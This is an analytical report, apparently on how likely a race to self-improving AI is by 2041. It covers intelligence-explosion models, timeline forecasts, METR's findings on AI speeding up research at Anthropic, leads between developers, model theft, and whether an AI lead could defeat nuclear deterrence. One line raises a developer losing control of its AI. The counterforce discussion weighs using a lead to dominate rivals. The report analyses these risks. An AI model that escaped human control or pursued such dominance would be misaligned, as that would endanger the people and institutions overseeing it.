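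For the efficiency condition, he estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold each year while the staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. The corresponding continuous growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, a ratio of 1.07.

The capability condition is harder to check, because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli checks it indirectly, using METR's time horizon. He assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length, and that longer tasks become rarer in a regular way. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and excludes the rest, which came from more compute. The result is 3.45, well above the threshold.

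He then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range of plausible values.

| Condition | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations in which it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both, producing an explosion | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and the data come from past AI development. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency, which gives the lower ratio in 80% of the simulations, is the more likely bottleneck. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produce an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

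Tadepalli's sources disagree most about efficiency growth. One measures how much less compute a model needs to answer a fixed set of science questions. Alone, it would give an efficiency ratio of about 1.4. Another counts only the improvements that help at every scale of training, and would give about 0.1. Tadepalli averages these with two others. His capability estimate rests on little data, because the regular decline in the number of tasks as they get longer is based on just 15 METR tasks of over four hours. Including tasks of over an hour would lower the capability ratio to about 1.4, which is still above the threshold.

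The model's most important omission is the compute for training new models and running experiments. It includes only the compute that runs the AI researchers, so it can't show whether a shortage of compute for training or experiments would stop an explosion. Tadepalli mentions an alternative measure of research effort that includes compute for experiments and grows faster than staff alone. Using it lowers the efficiency ratio from 1.07 to 0.80.

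Other omissions could cause the model to underestimate the chance of an explosion. In the model, some task always remains for humans, so it can't describe full automation. It also treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any human as only a more efficient worker on that one task, although good choices might save enormous amounts of work on other tasks.

### Obstacles and replies

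Sceptics doubt that such a loop could run for long. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), cites the philosopher David Thorstad in calling sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises as the quantity grows. In finite systems, obstacles usually bend the curve into an S shape long before it becomes vertical. Genewein and colleagues accept this, but say nobody knows at what point growth in automated AI research would start to slow.

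History supports the sceptics on diminishing returns. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. But better crops don't add researchers, and although better chips help engineers design chips, humans still do much of the work. With full automation, each software improvement would enlarge the whole research workforce, and *r* already accounts for diminishing returns. The historical pattern shows that ideas get harder to find, but not whether this workforce would grow fast enough to compensate.

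A shortage of compute is a more serious obstacle, because researchers have to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and other training runs that never became part of a product. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how easily research labour can replace compute. Its elasticity of substitution is 2.58 when all research compute is counted, which would mean that extra researchers can largely make up for scarce chips. But the estimate falls to about zero when only experiments near the size of the largest models are counted, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without more chips.

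The right answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Better algorithms reduce the compute an experiment needs, but they also make the best models effectively larger, so an experiment of the same relative size still uses the same share of the chips. Researchers can already predict some results from much smaller experiments, and an automated workforce might learn to do so more reliably. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and say that only more data could settle the question.

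Training data could also run short. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers now get around this by letting a model make many attempts and learn from those that pass an automatic check. This method suits AI research, where an AI can change a training program and measure the result, but not biology, where feedback comes from slow and expensive experiments. Even with a data shortage, AI might therefore continue to accelerate AI research, while its benefits reach other fields unevenly.

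Some tasks may resist automation. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* calculates that automating just 13% of tasks is enough for explosive growth, but only if the tasks left to humans never hold up the others. If they do, each additional AI worker contributes less and growth slows, though the article argues that automating new tasks quickly enough can offset this. Tadepalli's capability condition for AI research is much the same, and his central estimate suggests that automation is fast enough. Neither calculation identifies which tasks will be hardest to automate.

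Finally, training a leading model can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. But developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, and more efficient training reaches a given level of ability sooner. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how far these methods can go.

In practice, compute will not stay fixed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips give about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on them grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together these increase effective compute roughly tenfold a year. Better AI also brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. This wider loop is slower than the software loop because factories and power plants take years to build, but it could keep progress fast even if the software loop proved weak, with *r* below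 1.

### How explosive could it become?

Ord finds a flaw in the mathematics behind the most dramatic forecasts. In the example above with an *r* of 1.5, the doublings take 12 months, 8.5 months, 6 months and so on. Continued forever, they add up to about 41 months, so the formula gives infinite progress in that time. Nobody expects this to happen, but many models predict it whenever progress accelerates at all. Ord shows that they do so because they treat each improvement as feeding back into research instantly.

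Each trip around the loop takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. It might be seconds for a small change to the software around a model, months for a better training method, or decades for a new way of making chips. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Otherwise, only a finite number of trips fit into that time, and they can't add up to an infinite gain, however large the improvement from each. He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero, because the fastest loops change only a small part of what makes AI good at research.

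Suppose each trip around the loop makes AI 20% better. If a trip takes six months, AI becomes 1.4 times as good each year. As machines take over the research and the trip shortens to one month, AI becomes almost nine times as good each year. If the trip can't get any shorter, progress stops accelerating but remains extremely fast. Ord thinks an explosion might well follow this course, accelerating at first, then growing rapidly but steadily, and finally levelling off as AI approaches some limit. A developer could gain a great deal from such a loop even if it stopped accelerating after a year or two, though how long the lead would last depends on how quickly rivals could copy the loop.

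Ord also argues that measurements over a limited period can't prove whether an explosion is under way, because growth that looks too slow now could speed up later, and growth that looks explosive could run into a limit. Measurements are still evidence, but they are noisy, and small differences near the threshold can greatly change the outcome. Tadepalli's efficiency ratio of 1.07 is very close to the threshold of 1. Ord suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times, which would show whether the loop was getting faster.

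Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for their own research, a basic figure needed to estimate how much AI contributes to that research. For now, rivals must judge the strength of a developer's feedback loop from rumours, recruitment and occasional announcements.

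## When do forecasters expect AI to take over AI research?

Recent forecasts of when AI will take over AI research mostly fall between 2027 and 2030. Surveys about when AI will outperform people in every occupation give dates near 2050 or much later, but a race to recursive AGI requires only that AI take over AI research.

### Which event?

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, defines its first milestone, an "automated coder", as reached when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. In the group's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a company has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather rely on AI alone for research than on the best human researchers working without AI. A more demanding milestone is "top-expert-dominating AI", which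 is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

The superhuman AI researcher is the closest of these milestones to recursive AGI. An automated coder may still need people to decide which experiments are worth running, a skill AI researchers call research taste. A race doesn't require AI to automate all white-collar work.

Other forecasters use different tests. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, asks about a "weakly general" AI and about a "first general AI system", which must also guide a robot in assembling a model car. Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group with a strong record on current events, chose an adversarial Turing test, in which the judges try to unmask the AI and the human participants try to prove they are human. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys AI researchers about full automation. The panel in the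 Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) considers AI that beats nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

People inside the companies have given dates too. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had given probabilities for an AI building its own successor without human involvement. OpenAI is targeting March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports. The last column of the table is this report's own inference.

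| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Made in | Chance by the end of 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Brendan Halstead) | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | August 2026 | Over 80% |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 | Well over 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 | Higher than 35–65% |
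| Jack Clark | AI that builds its successor without humans | About 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 | May 2026 | Over 60% |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 | September 2026 | None given |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | Median of August 2028 | July 2026 | Over 50% |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | Median of October 2032 | July 2026 | Over 50% |
| Samotsvety | AI that passes an adversarial Turing test | 50% by 2041 | January 2023 | About 50% |
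| AI Impacts survey | AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people | Median of 2047 | 2023 | Under 50% |
| AI Impacts survey | Full automation of every occupation | Median of 2116 | 2023 | Well under 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI better than most professionals in every non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 | Under 40% |

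The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The actual chance of reaching a milestone by a given date must be lower than forecast, because companies or governments might slow down.

Samotsvety's "50% by 2041" forecast was made by eight forecasters in January 2023, two months before the release of GPT-4, according to the group's own page. Some accounts misdate it to January 2026. The year 2041 is an average, raised by two forecasters who gave 2050 and 2060. The other six gave years between 2034 and 2039, and the median of all eight is 2038.

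The Forecasting Research Institute's median year of 2050 needs to be corrected to a later date instead, because it assumes that AGI will arrive before 2100. Its experts gave that an 80% chance, so their chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly half of 80%, or 40%, and their chance by 2041 is lower still.

### How wording changes the date

In AI Impacts' survey of 2,778 researchers, the forecasts depended heavily on the question. AI Impacts asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, and the median answer was 2116, 69 years later.

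Futures of Intelligence's *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026) concludes from this kind of gap that most arguments about AGI dates are about definitions. Definitions can't fully explain the gap here, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The researchers were probably picturing different things, such as a list of tasks in one case and a hospital without doctors in the other, and few can have had a firm date in mind. Neither figure is much help in predicting when AI will be able to do AI research.

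Different definitions explain the gap between Metaculus's two dates. Its users expect the harder milestone about four years after the easier one, which is plausible because only the harder one involves a robot.

### What changed in November 2026

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought there was a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. His colleague Eli Lifland's median was about 2030. By 10 November, they and their co-authors all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They name a report published five days earlier as the biggest reason.

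METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports an 11-week investigation of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It estimated overall that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

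*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. Anthropic had previously reported no sustained doubling. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Her simplest extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

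Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. They use several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to simulations that match the 1.7 estimate, gives February 2027.

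The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on about a year of data from one company, and outsiders can't check much of that data. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but overall progress only doubled, so forecasts that extrapolate from such reports may give dates that are too early.

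Some people who accept METR's findings still expect a later date. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that others are overreacting. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

The writer Ramez Naam disputes these forecasts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, citing data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks that are tidier than real work. His comparison is good evidence against assuming that an AI that passes test tasks of a given length can do any job of the same length. It is weaker evidence against METR's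 conclusion, because that conclusion concerns the overall pace at Anthropic, and he had little data on that company.

### How the methods have performed

Trend extrapolation is the simplest method. The AI Futures Project applies it to how much AI speeds up programmers. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

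The date depends little on the initial speedup from AI. If AI made programmers only 4% faster, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, the date would be spring 2030. If it made them four times as fast, as a survey of Anthropic's staff suggested, it would be autumn 2027. But if the gain doubled every ten months instead of every five, the date would move from May 2028 to early 2030, and if growth stopped being exponential, the calculation would no longer hold.

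Extrapolations have recently underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best AI would have a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR measured a new model at about 12 hours, and Cotra judged her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours.

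Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments that AI might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but it didn't. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* recounts that forecast timelines became much shorter after the first reasoning models in late 2024, then lengthened in the second half of 2025 to beyond where they had started. Greenblatt later changed his mind again, predicting in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that by the end of 2026 AI would complete half of certain software tasks that take people years, provided the results were easy to check and the tasks needed few new ideas. But Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating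 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Growth models simulate how AI feeds back into research, so they can capture an acceleration that a straight line misses, but they also rely on more assumptions that could be wrong. In August, even the fastest version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues now infer for November. The group's record before that had been mixed. It calculated in August that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. An earlier figure was 65%, but a critic quoted by Second Thoughts replied that this mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres, and that the speed-up from AI was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The leading companies' revenue, however, later overtook the scenario's forecast. Forecasters who use a model also still have to rely on judgement. One member of the AI Futures Project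 said that he and Kokotajlo chose different settings for the model. He guessed that the biggest of their other reasons for expecting an automated coder at different times was a "pure vibes-level difference".

Expert surveys reach more people, most of whom haven't staked their reputations on an early date. But the results are unstable. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for when machines could do every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

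Crowds and superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting current events, have also struggled to forecast AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it, since events they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Metaculus users have at times moved their forecasts later. In December 2025 they expected weakly general AI in October 2027, but seven months later they expected it in August 2028.

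Eighteen months is a short test for forecasts that run to 2041. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* warns that skill at predicting the near future may not carry over to unprecedented events, and Samotsvety says its own record comes mostly from questions settled within a year. AI systems now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. But earlier systems did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions, such as what would follow if a particular party won an election.

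Company leaders' relatively good record doesn't extend to their boldest claims. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI", roughly the equal of Nobel laureates in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned this into a checkable prediction and judged it unlikely to come true. The forecasters who expect automated research soonest are also a small, connected group. Cotra, Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland thank one another for comments on their posts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent forecasters would be.

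These disputes over the exact date matter less when the deadline is the end of 2041. Even if the AI Futures Project's forecasts were ten years too early, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2037. The low figures in the table mostly concern AI that can do everything, so they are weak evidence that humans will still be doing AI research. The best reason for doubt is Naam's argument that the messy part of the work could remain too hard for AI long after it has mastered the rest.

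### Why a race can start years earlier

Competitors have to act on their forecasts, because assembling what they need takes time. A company that expects automated research in 2032 and needs three years to build its data centres must start by 2029. Similarly, President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing eight years before it happened.

A competitor that fears coming second will act earlier still. Samotsvety's forecasters on average gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2041. If two governments both believed this forecast, one that would accept only a 10% chance of being late would need to be ready 15 years before one that would accept a 50% chance.

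New forecasts can therefore start a race sooner even if the prize looks no larger, as in the model by Abraham and colleagues. Kokotajlo thinks AI leaders already fear coming second. In *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, an October 2026 report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, he says that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk each worry that a rival who gets AGI first could become a dictator. He put the chance of superintelligence by 2029 at about 50%. But an early forecast can also be an argument for stopping, and Lifland and colleagues used theirs to call for an industry-wide pause.

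A race could begin even if the forecasts are wrong, and it would count even if nobody finished it. A race by 2041 could therefore be more likely than the capability by 2041.

It could also be lower, because a very early arrival might leave no time for a race that everyone recognises. METR found that much of the acceleration it measured came from unreleased models that Anthropic had trained between July and October 2026. If one company's internal models could take over its research in 2027, its rivals and their governments might have only months to notice, believe it and respond.

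## Would the first to succeed take everything?

The first competitor to build recursive AGI would probably gain a large lead. It would take everything only if it could use that lead to disable its rivals or keep them behind permanently. One company might do this to other companies, but a state would find it much harder to do this to a nuclear-armed rival.

### The case for a decisive lead

Under the dominance doctrine, a small head start grows once AI speeds up its own development. The leader then turns its superior AI into military or economic power before its rivals finish their own projects.

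Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation, and they compare a state that alone possessed it to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overturn the nuclear balance and impose its will on every rival. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue opponents by other means, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys critical infrastructure, but nuclear weapons would still deter it from going further.

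Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives several reasons why an AI project might keep its lead better than earlier innovators did, as summarised in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation that disputes his conclusion. Employees leak secrets and pursue their own interests, whereas the parts of an AI system could all serve one goal. A rival that learned the leader's method would still need time to rebuild its project around it. An AI might also lack the doubts and coordination problems that can keep human organisations from using a decisive advantage. For example, the United States did not use its four-year monopoly on nuclear weapons to rule the world, although even Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

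### What a four-month head start is worth

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one four months behind the other, and each starts working at ten times today's pace once its AI reaches a certain level. In the four months after the leader reaches that level, it makes as much progress as it would in 40 months at today's pace. By then the follower has only just reached the same level, so the gap has grown from four months of today's progress to 40.

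What happens next depends on the follower and on how long the speed-up lasts. The gaps in this table are in months of progress at today's pace.

| Scenario | Gap four months after the leader speeds up | Gap after eight months |
|---|---|---|
| The follower never speeds up | 40 | 76 |
| The follower speeds up when it reaches the same level | 40 | 40 |
| Each developer returns to today's pace after four fast months | 40 | 4 |
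| The follower copies some of the leader's tools at once and works at five times today's pace until it reaches the same level | 8 | 8 |
| The follower steals the leader's model after four months and has it running two weeks later | 40 | 5 |

In the second row, the follower is always four calendar months behind, so a 40-month gap is decisive only if the leader can use it to do something irreversible within four months.

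Copying tools early helps the follower a lot because it shortens the period in which only the leader is fast. At five times today's pace, the follower reaches the threshold in about 24 days, during which the leader makes only eight months of progress.

If research kept accelerating, the gap in progress would keep growing, even if the follower stayed only four months behind. If the pace doubled every four months, so would the gap. But even a tenfold speed-up is a projection. At the doubled pace that METR estimates for Anthropic, a four-month head start equals eight months of research at the earlier pace.

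Nobody knows how large a lead would have to be for the leader to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in capability would let whoever takes it dominate everyone below. If AI advances through levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The result would then depend on the size of the lead rather than on who crosses some threshold first.

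### How large are today's leads?

Leads among released models are short. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14, but cites only "recent market data" for this. Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, has put the average gap since 2023 at about seven months. It also estimated in late 2025 that the best open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models overall by about three months.

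First place also changed 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. Graylin points to 2025 data from Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several companies, in which the most-used model changed nearly every month.

If AI research moved at ten times today's pace, a seven-week lead would equal about 16 months of today's progress, a three-month lead 30 months, and a seven-month lead almost six years. Short leads in the past therefore do not guarantee a small gap later. They were measured when research was much slower, and only among models that companies chose to release. A developer that kept its best AI for its own research could be much further ahead than public rankings showed.

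The lead changes often, so any of several competitors could be ahead when an acceleration begins, and luck might decide which one. That gives each of them a reason to keep trying.

### How followers catch up

A follower might steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a framework with five security levels, the highest of which would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three and are very unlikely to reach level four or five within a few months. A thief with enough skill and chips could eliminate most of the leader's advantage, as in the last row of the table.

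Followers also have legal ways to catch up, such as reading published research, hiring the leader's staff, and training their own models on the leader's outputs (distillation). Graylin says that most or all AI companies distil one another's models, and that Chinese developers usually publish detailed papers with their major releases. If extra compute and data bring ever smaller gains, catching up also costs less than moving ahead.

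A leader could close some of these routes. It could stop publishing, use its AI to strengthen its security, and keep its best model away from customers so that nobody could copy the outputs. It would then lose the revenue from that model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better security might work, depending on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

Chips are harder to copy than software. A follower that stole the leader's model but had a fifth of its chips could run only a fifth as many copies, and would have less compute for experiments. The leader could then keep pulling away even though both had the same AI. Graylin doubts that restricting chips can preserve a lead, because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed while the United States tightened its export controls. But humans did most of the research during that period, and chips would matter more if AI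 running on them did the research instead.

If the leader lost control of its AI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, no person or group would hold the advantage at all.

### Closed laboratories and shared progress

Sharing can speed up the whole field while shrinking the leader's advantage. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this by giving each developer a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. As in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, the feedback can sustain itself only if each improvement leads to another at least as large, which here means a reproduction number of at least 1. The model then adds the improvements that spread between developers.

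In an example with invented numbers, each improvement at one of two laboratories produces 0.7 times as much further improvement there and 0.4 times as much at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they can. An improvement of 1 at one laboratory leads to a total of 1.1 in the next round and 1.21 in the one after, while the difference between the two laboratories' improvements shrinks from 1 to 0.3 and then to 0.09.

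Now suppose improvements don't spread, and each one produces 1.1 times as much in the laboratory that made it. The total grows at the same rate as before, but the leader gets the whole gain, and the difference between the laboratories grows to 1.1 and then 1.21. Recursive improvement therefore favours the leader only if the leader keeps enough of the benefit.

Burtsev simulates three versions of the future.

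| Scenario | Research effort compared with the baseline | Delay before an improvement speeds up research | First AGI | First superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 times | 0.3 years | 10.4 years | 16.5 years |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 times | 0.5 years | 9.8 years | 12.6 years |
| Global competition | 1.2 times | 1 year | 9.0 years | 13.4 years |

In the first scenario, the gap between the laboratories gradually widens, and the move from AGI to superintelligence takes 6.1 years. In the second, that move takes only 2.8 years, even though no developer's feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

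Burtsev chose these parameters to illustrate the mechanisms, so the dates are not forecasts. Even the order of the scenarios depends on his assumption about how strongly improvements spread. The model does show that very rapid progress need not produce a single winner.

### From better AI to military power

A state can't use a research lead in war until it turns the research into working weapons, trained forces and plans. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) studied how electricity changed warfare and concluded that general-purpose technologies affect armed forces broadly but slowly. Many of the effects come through the civilian economy, so they favour countries with a strong industrial base. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and that slow progress in robotics could hold back their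 production.

Armed forces are also slow to adopt software. Graylin says American approval of AI for classified military use can take over 12 months. He cites reports that the United States used a 20-month-old model to plan recent operations against Iran. A military that uses such old models gains little from a three-month lead in the laboratory.

Supporters of the decisive-lead argument can reply that advanced AI, unlike electricity, could design its own uses, including the weapon, the factory and the training programme, which might greatly shorten the delay. But someone would still have to obtain materials, build and test machines, and settle disputes between the organisations involved. A 40-month lead in software doesn't make physical processes, such as the setting of concrete, ten times faster.

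Cyberattacks are the most plausible exception, because they need no new factories. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the Perry World House collection, accepts that a state could greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least briefly, if its AI could remove all enemy intrusions from its own systems while disabling the enemy's command and communications. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. Rivals may also catch up quickly. According to Graylin, new benchmarks showed that the publicly available GPT-5.5 matched the cyber abilities of Anthropic's more restricted Mythos model.

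A follower can resist domination without matching everything the leader has. Wu notes that acquiring enough power to resist usually takes less time than acquiring enough to dominate.

### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

A leader that wanted a strategic monopoly would have to escape nuclear retaliation, which Fearon argues is extremely unlikely. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so a much weaker state can deter a stronger one. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Even huge economic growth from AI would not change that.

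Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome.

The leader could escape this only by destroying its rival's nuclear forces in a first strike or by building a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons and destroy them almost simultaneously, and nobody could rehearse the full operation. Suppose the rival has 300 warheads and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The attacker would have only about a 5% chance of destroying them all. On average three warheads would survive, but a single missed submarine could leave dozens.

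Fearon also expects the rival to respond. It could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and hide weapons in the oceans or even inside the attacker's country. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where anti-submarine forces couldn't reach them. A perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb already smuggled into the country. Fearon makes one exception for AI that could control people's minds, which would defeat these measures but also create much bigger problems.

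In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, an interview from November 2025, the two guests give retaliation similar weight. They think AI's power to confer total dominance will remain limited as long as nuclear states can strike back after an attack.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the best case against this view. Pimpale thinks the obstacles have held because overcoming them costs too much, and that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defence loses. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defence would win. The leader could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in space, as well as radar satellites and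 underwater drones to track submarines.

Combining weapons matters more than any one of them. In the example with 300 warheads, a shield that stopped 90% of the warheads surviving a first strike would raise the chance that none got through from 5% to 74%. Pimpale adds that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, reducing the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands. A government might then be more willing to consider such a strike.

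His cost figures don't support a tenfold saving by themselves. At the two space companies he examines, research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold, and the $10 million interceptor would still cost over $3 million. For a tenfold saving, production costs would also have to fall by about 70–80%. Some of that reduction is possible, because production includes office work and expensive components. Pimpale says a device that satellites use for orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

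Time is an even greater problem for the leader. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* estimates that going from a sufficient AI lead to being able to carry out such a strike would take two to five years. A follower four months behind would have AI as good as the leader's current AI long before then, and could use it to cut costs and design countermeasures. The plan works only if the follower stays far behind for years, perhaps because it lacks chips or the leader sabotages its projects.

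Fearon's argument is therefore persuasive if the lead lasts months, and less so if it lasts many years. Pimpale expects the leader to improve its weapons faster than the follower can adapt. But the follower needs only a few of its warheads to survive, and the leader can't be sure of destroying them all.

The attempt could be dangerous even if it failed. Pimpale expects governments that fear for their deterrent to build more weapons and rely more on launching before an attack arrives. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, argues that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A government might attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never technically possible.

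### A winner among companies, a winner among states

Taking everything would be easier for a company than for a country, because a company doesn't have to defeat anyone's nuclear weapons. It could take over its industry if it kept its best AI for research, had more chips than its rivals, and spent its profits on still more chips. Competitors might survive by selling older or cheaper models but never reach the frontier again.

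The current AI market shows little sign of a single winner taking everything. Graylin says that Chinese models released in early 2026 came within a few percent of the leading American ones and cost about a tenth as much to use. When customers can switch easily, a slightly better model gives its maker only a temporary advantage. A company that automated its research would need those customers less, but it would still need money for chips. Its government could also force it to share the technology with domestic rivals.

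For states, much of the gain from AI depends on how widely people use it. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) reviews a book in which Ding argues that nations rise by spreading general-purpose technologies across their economies, rather than by dominating a few leading industries. A country could therefore build the best AI and still gain less from it than a rival that used a slightly older version throughout its economy.

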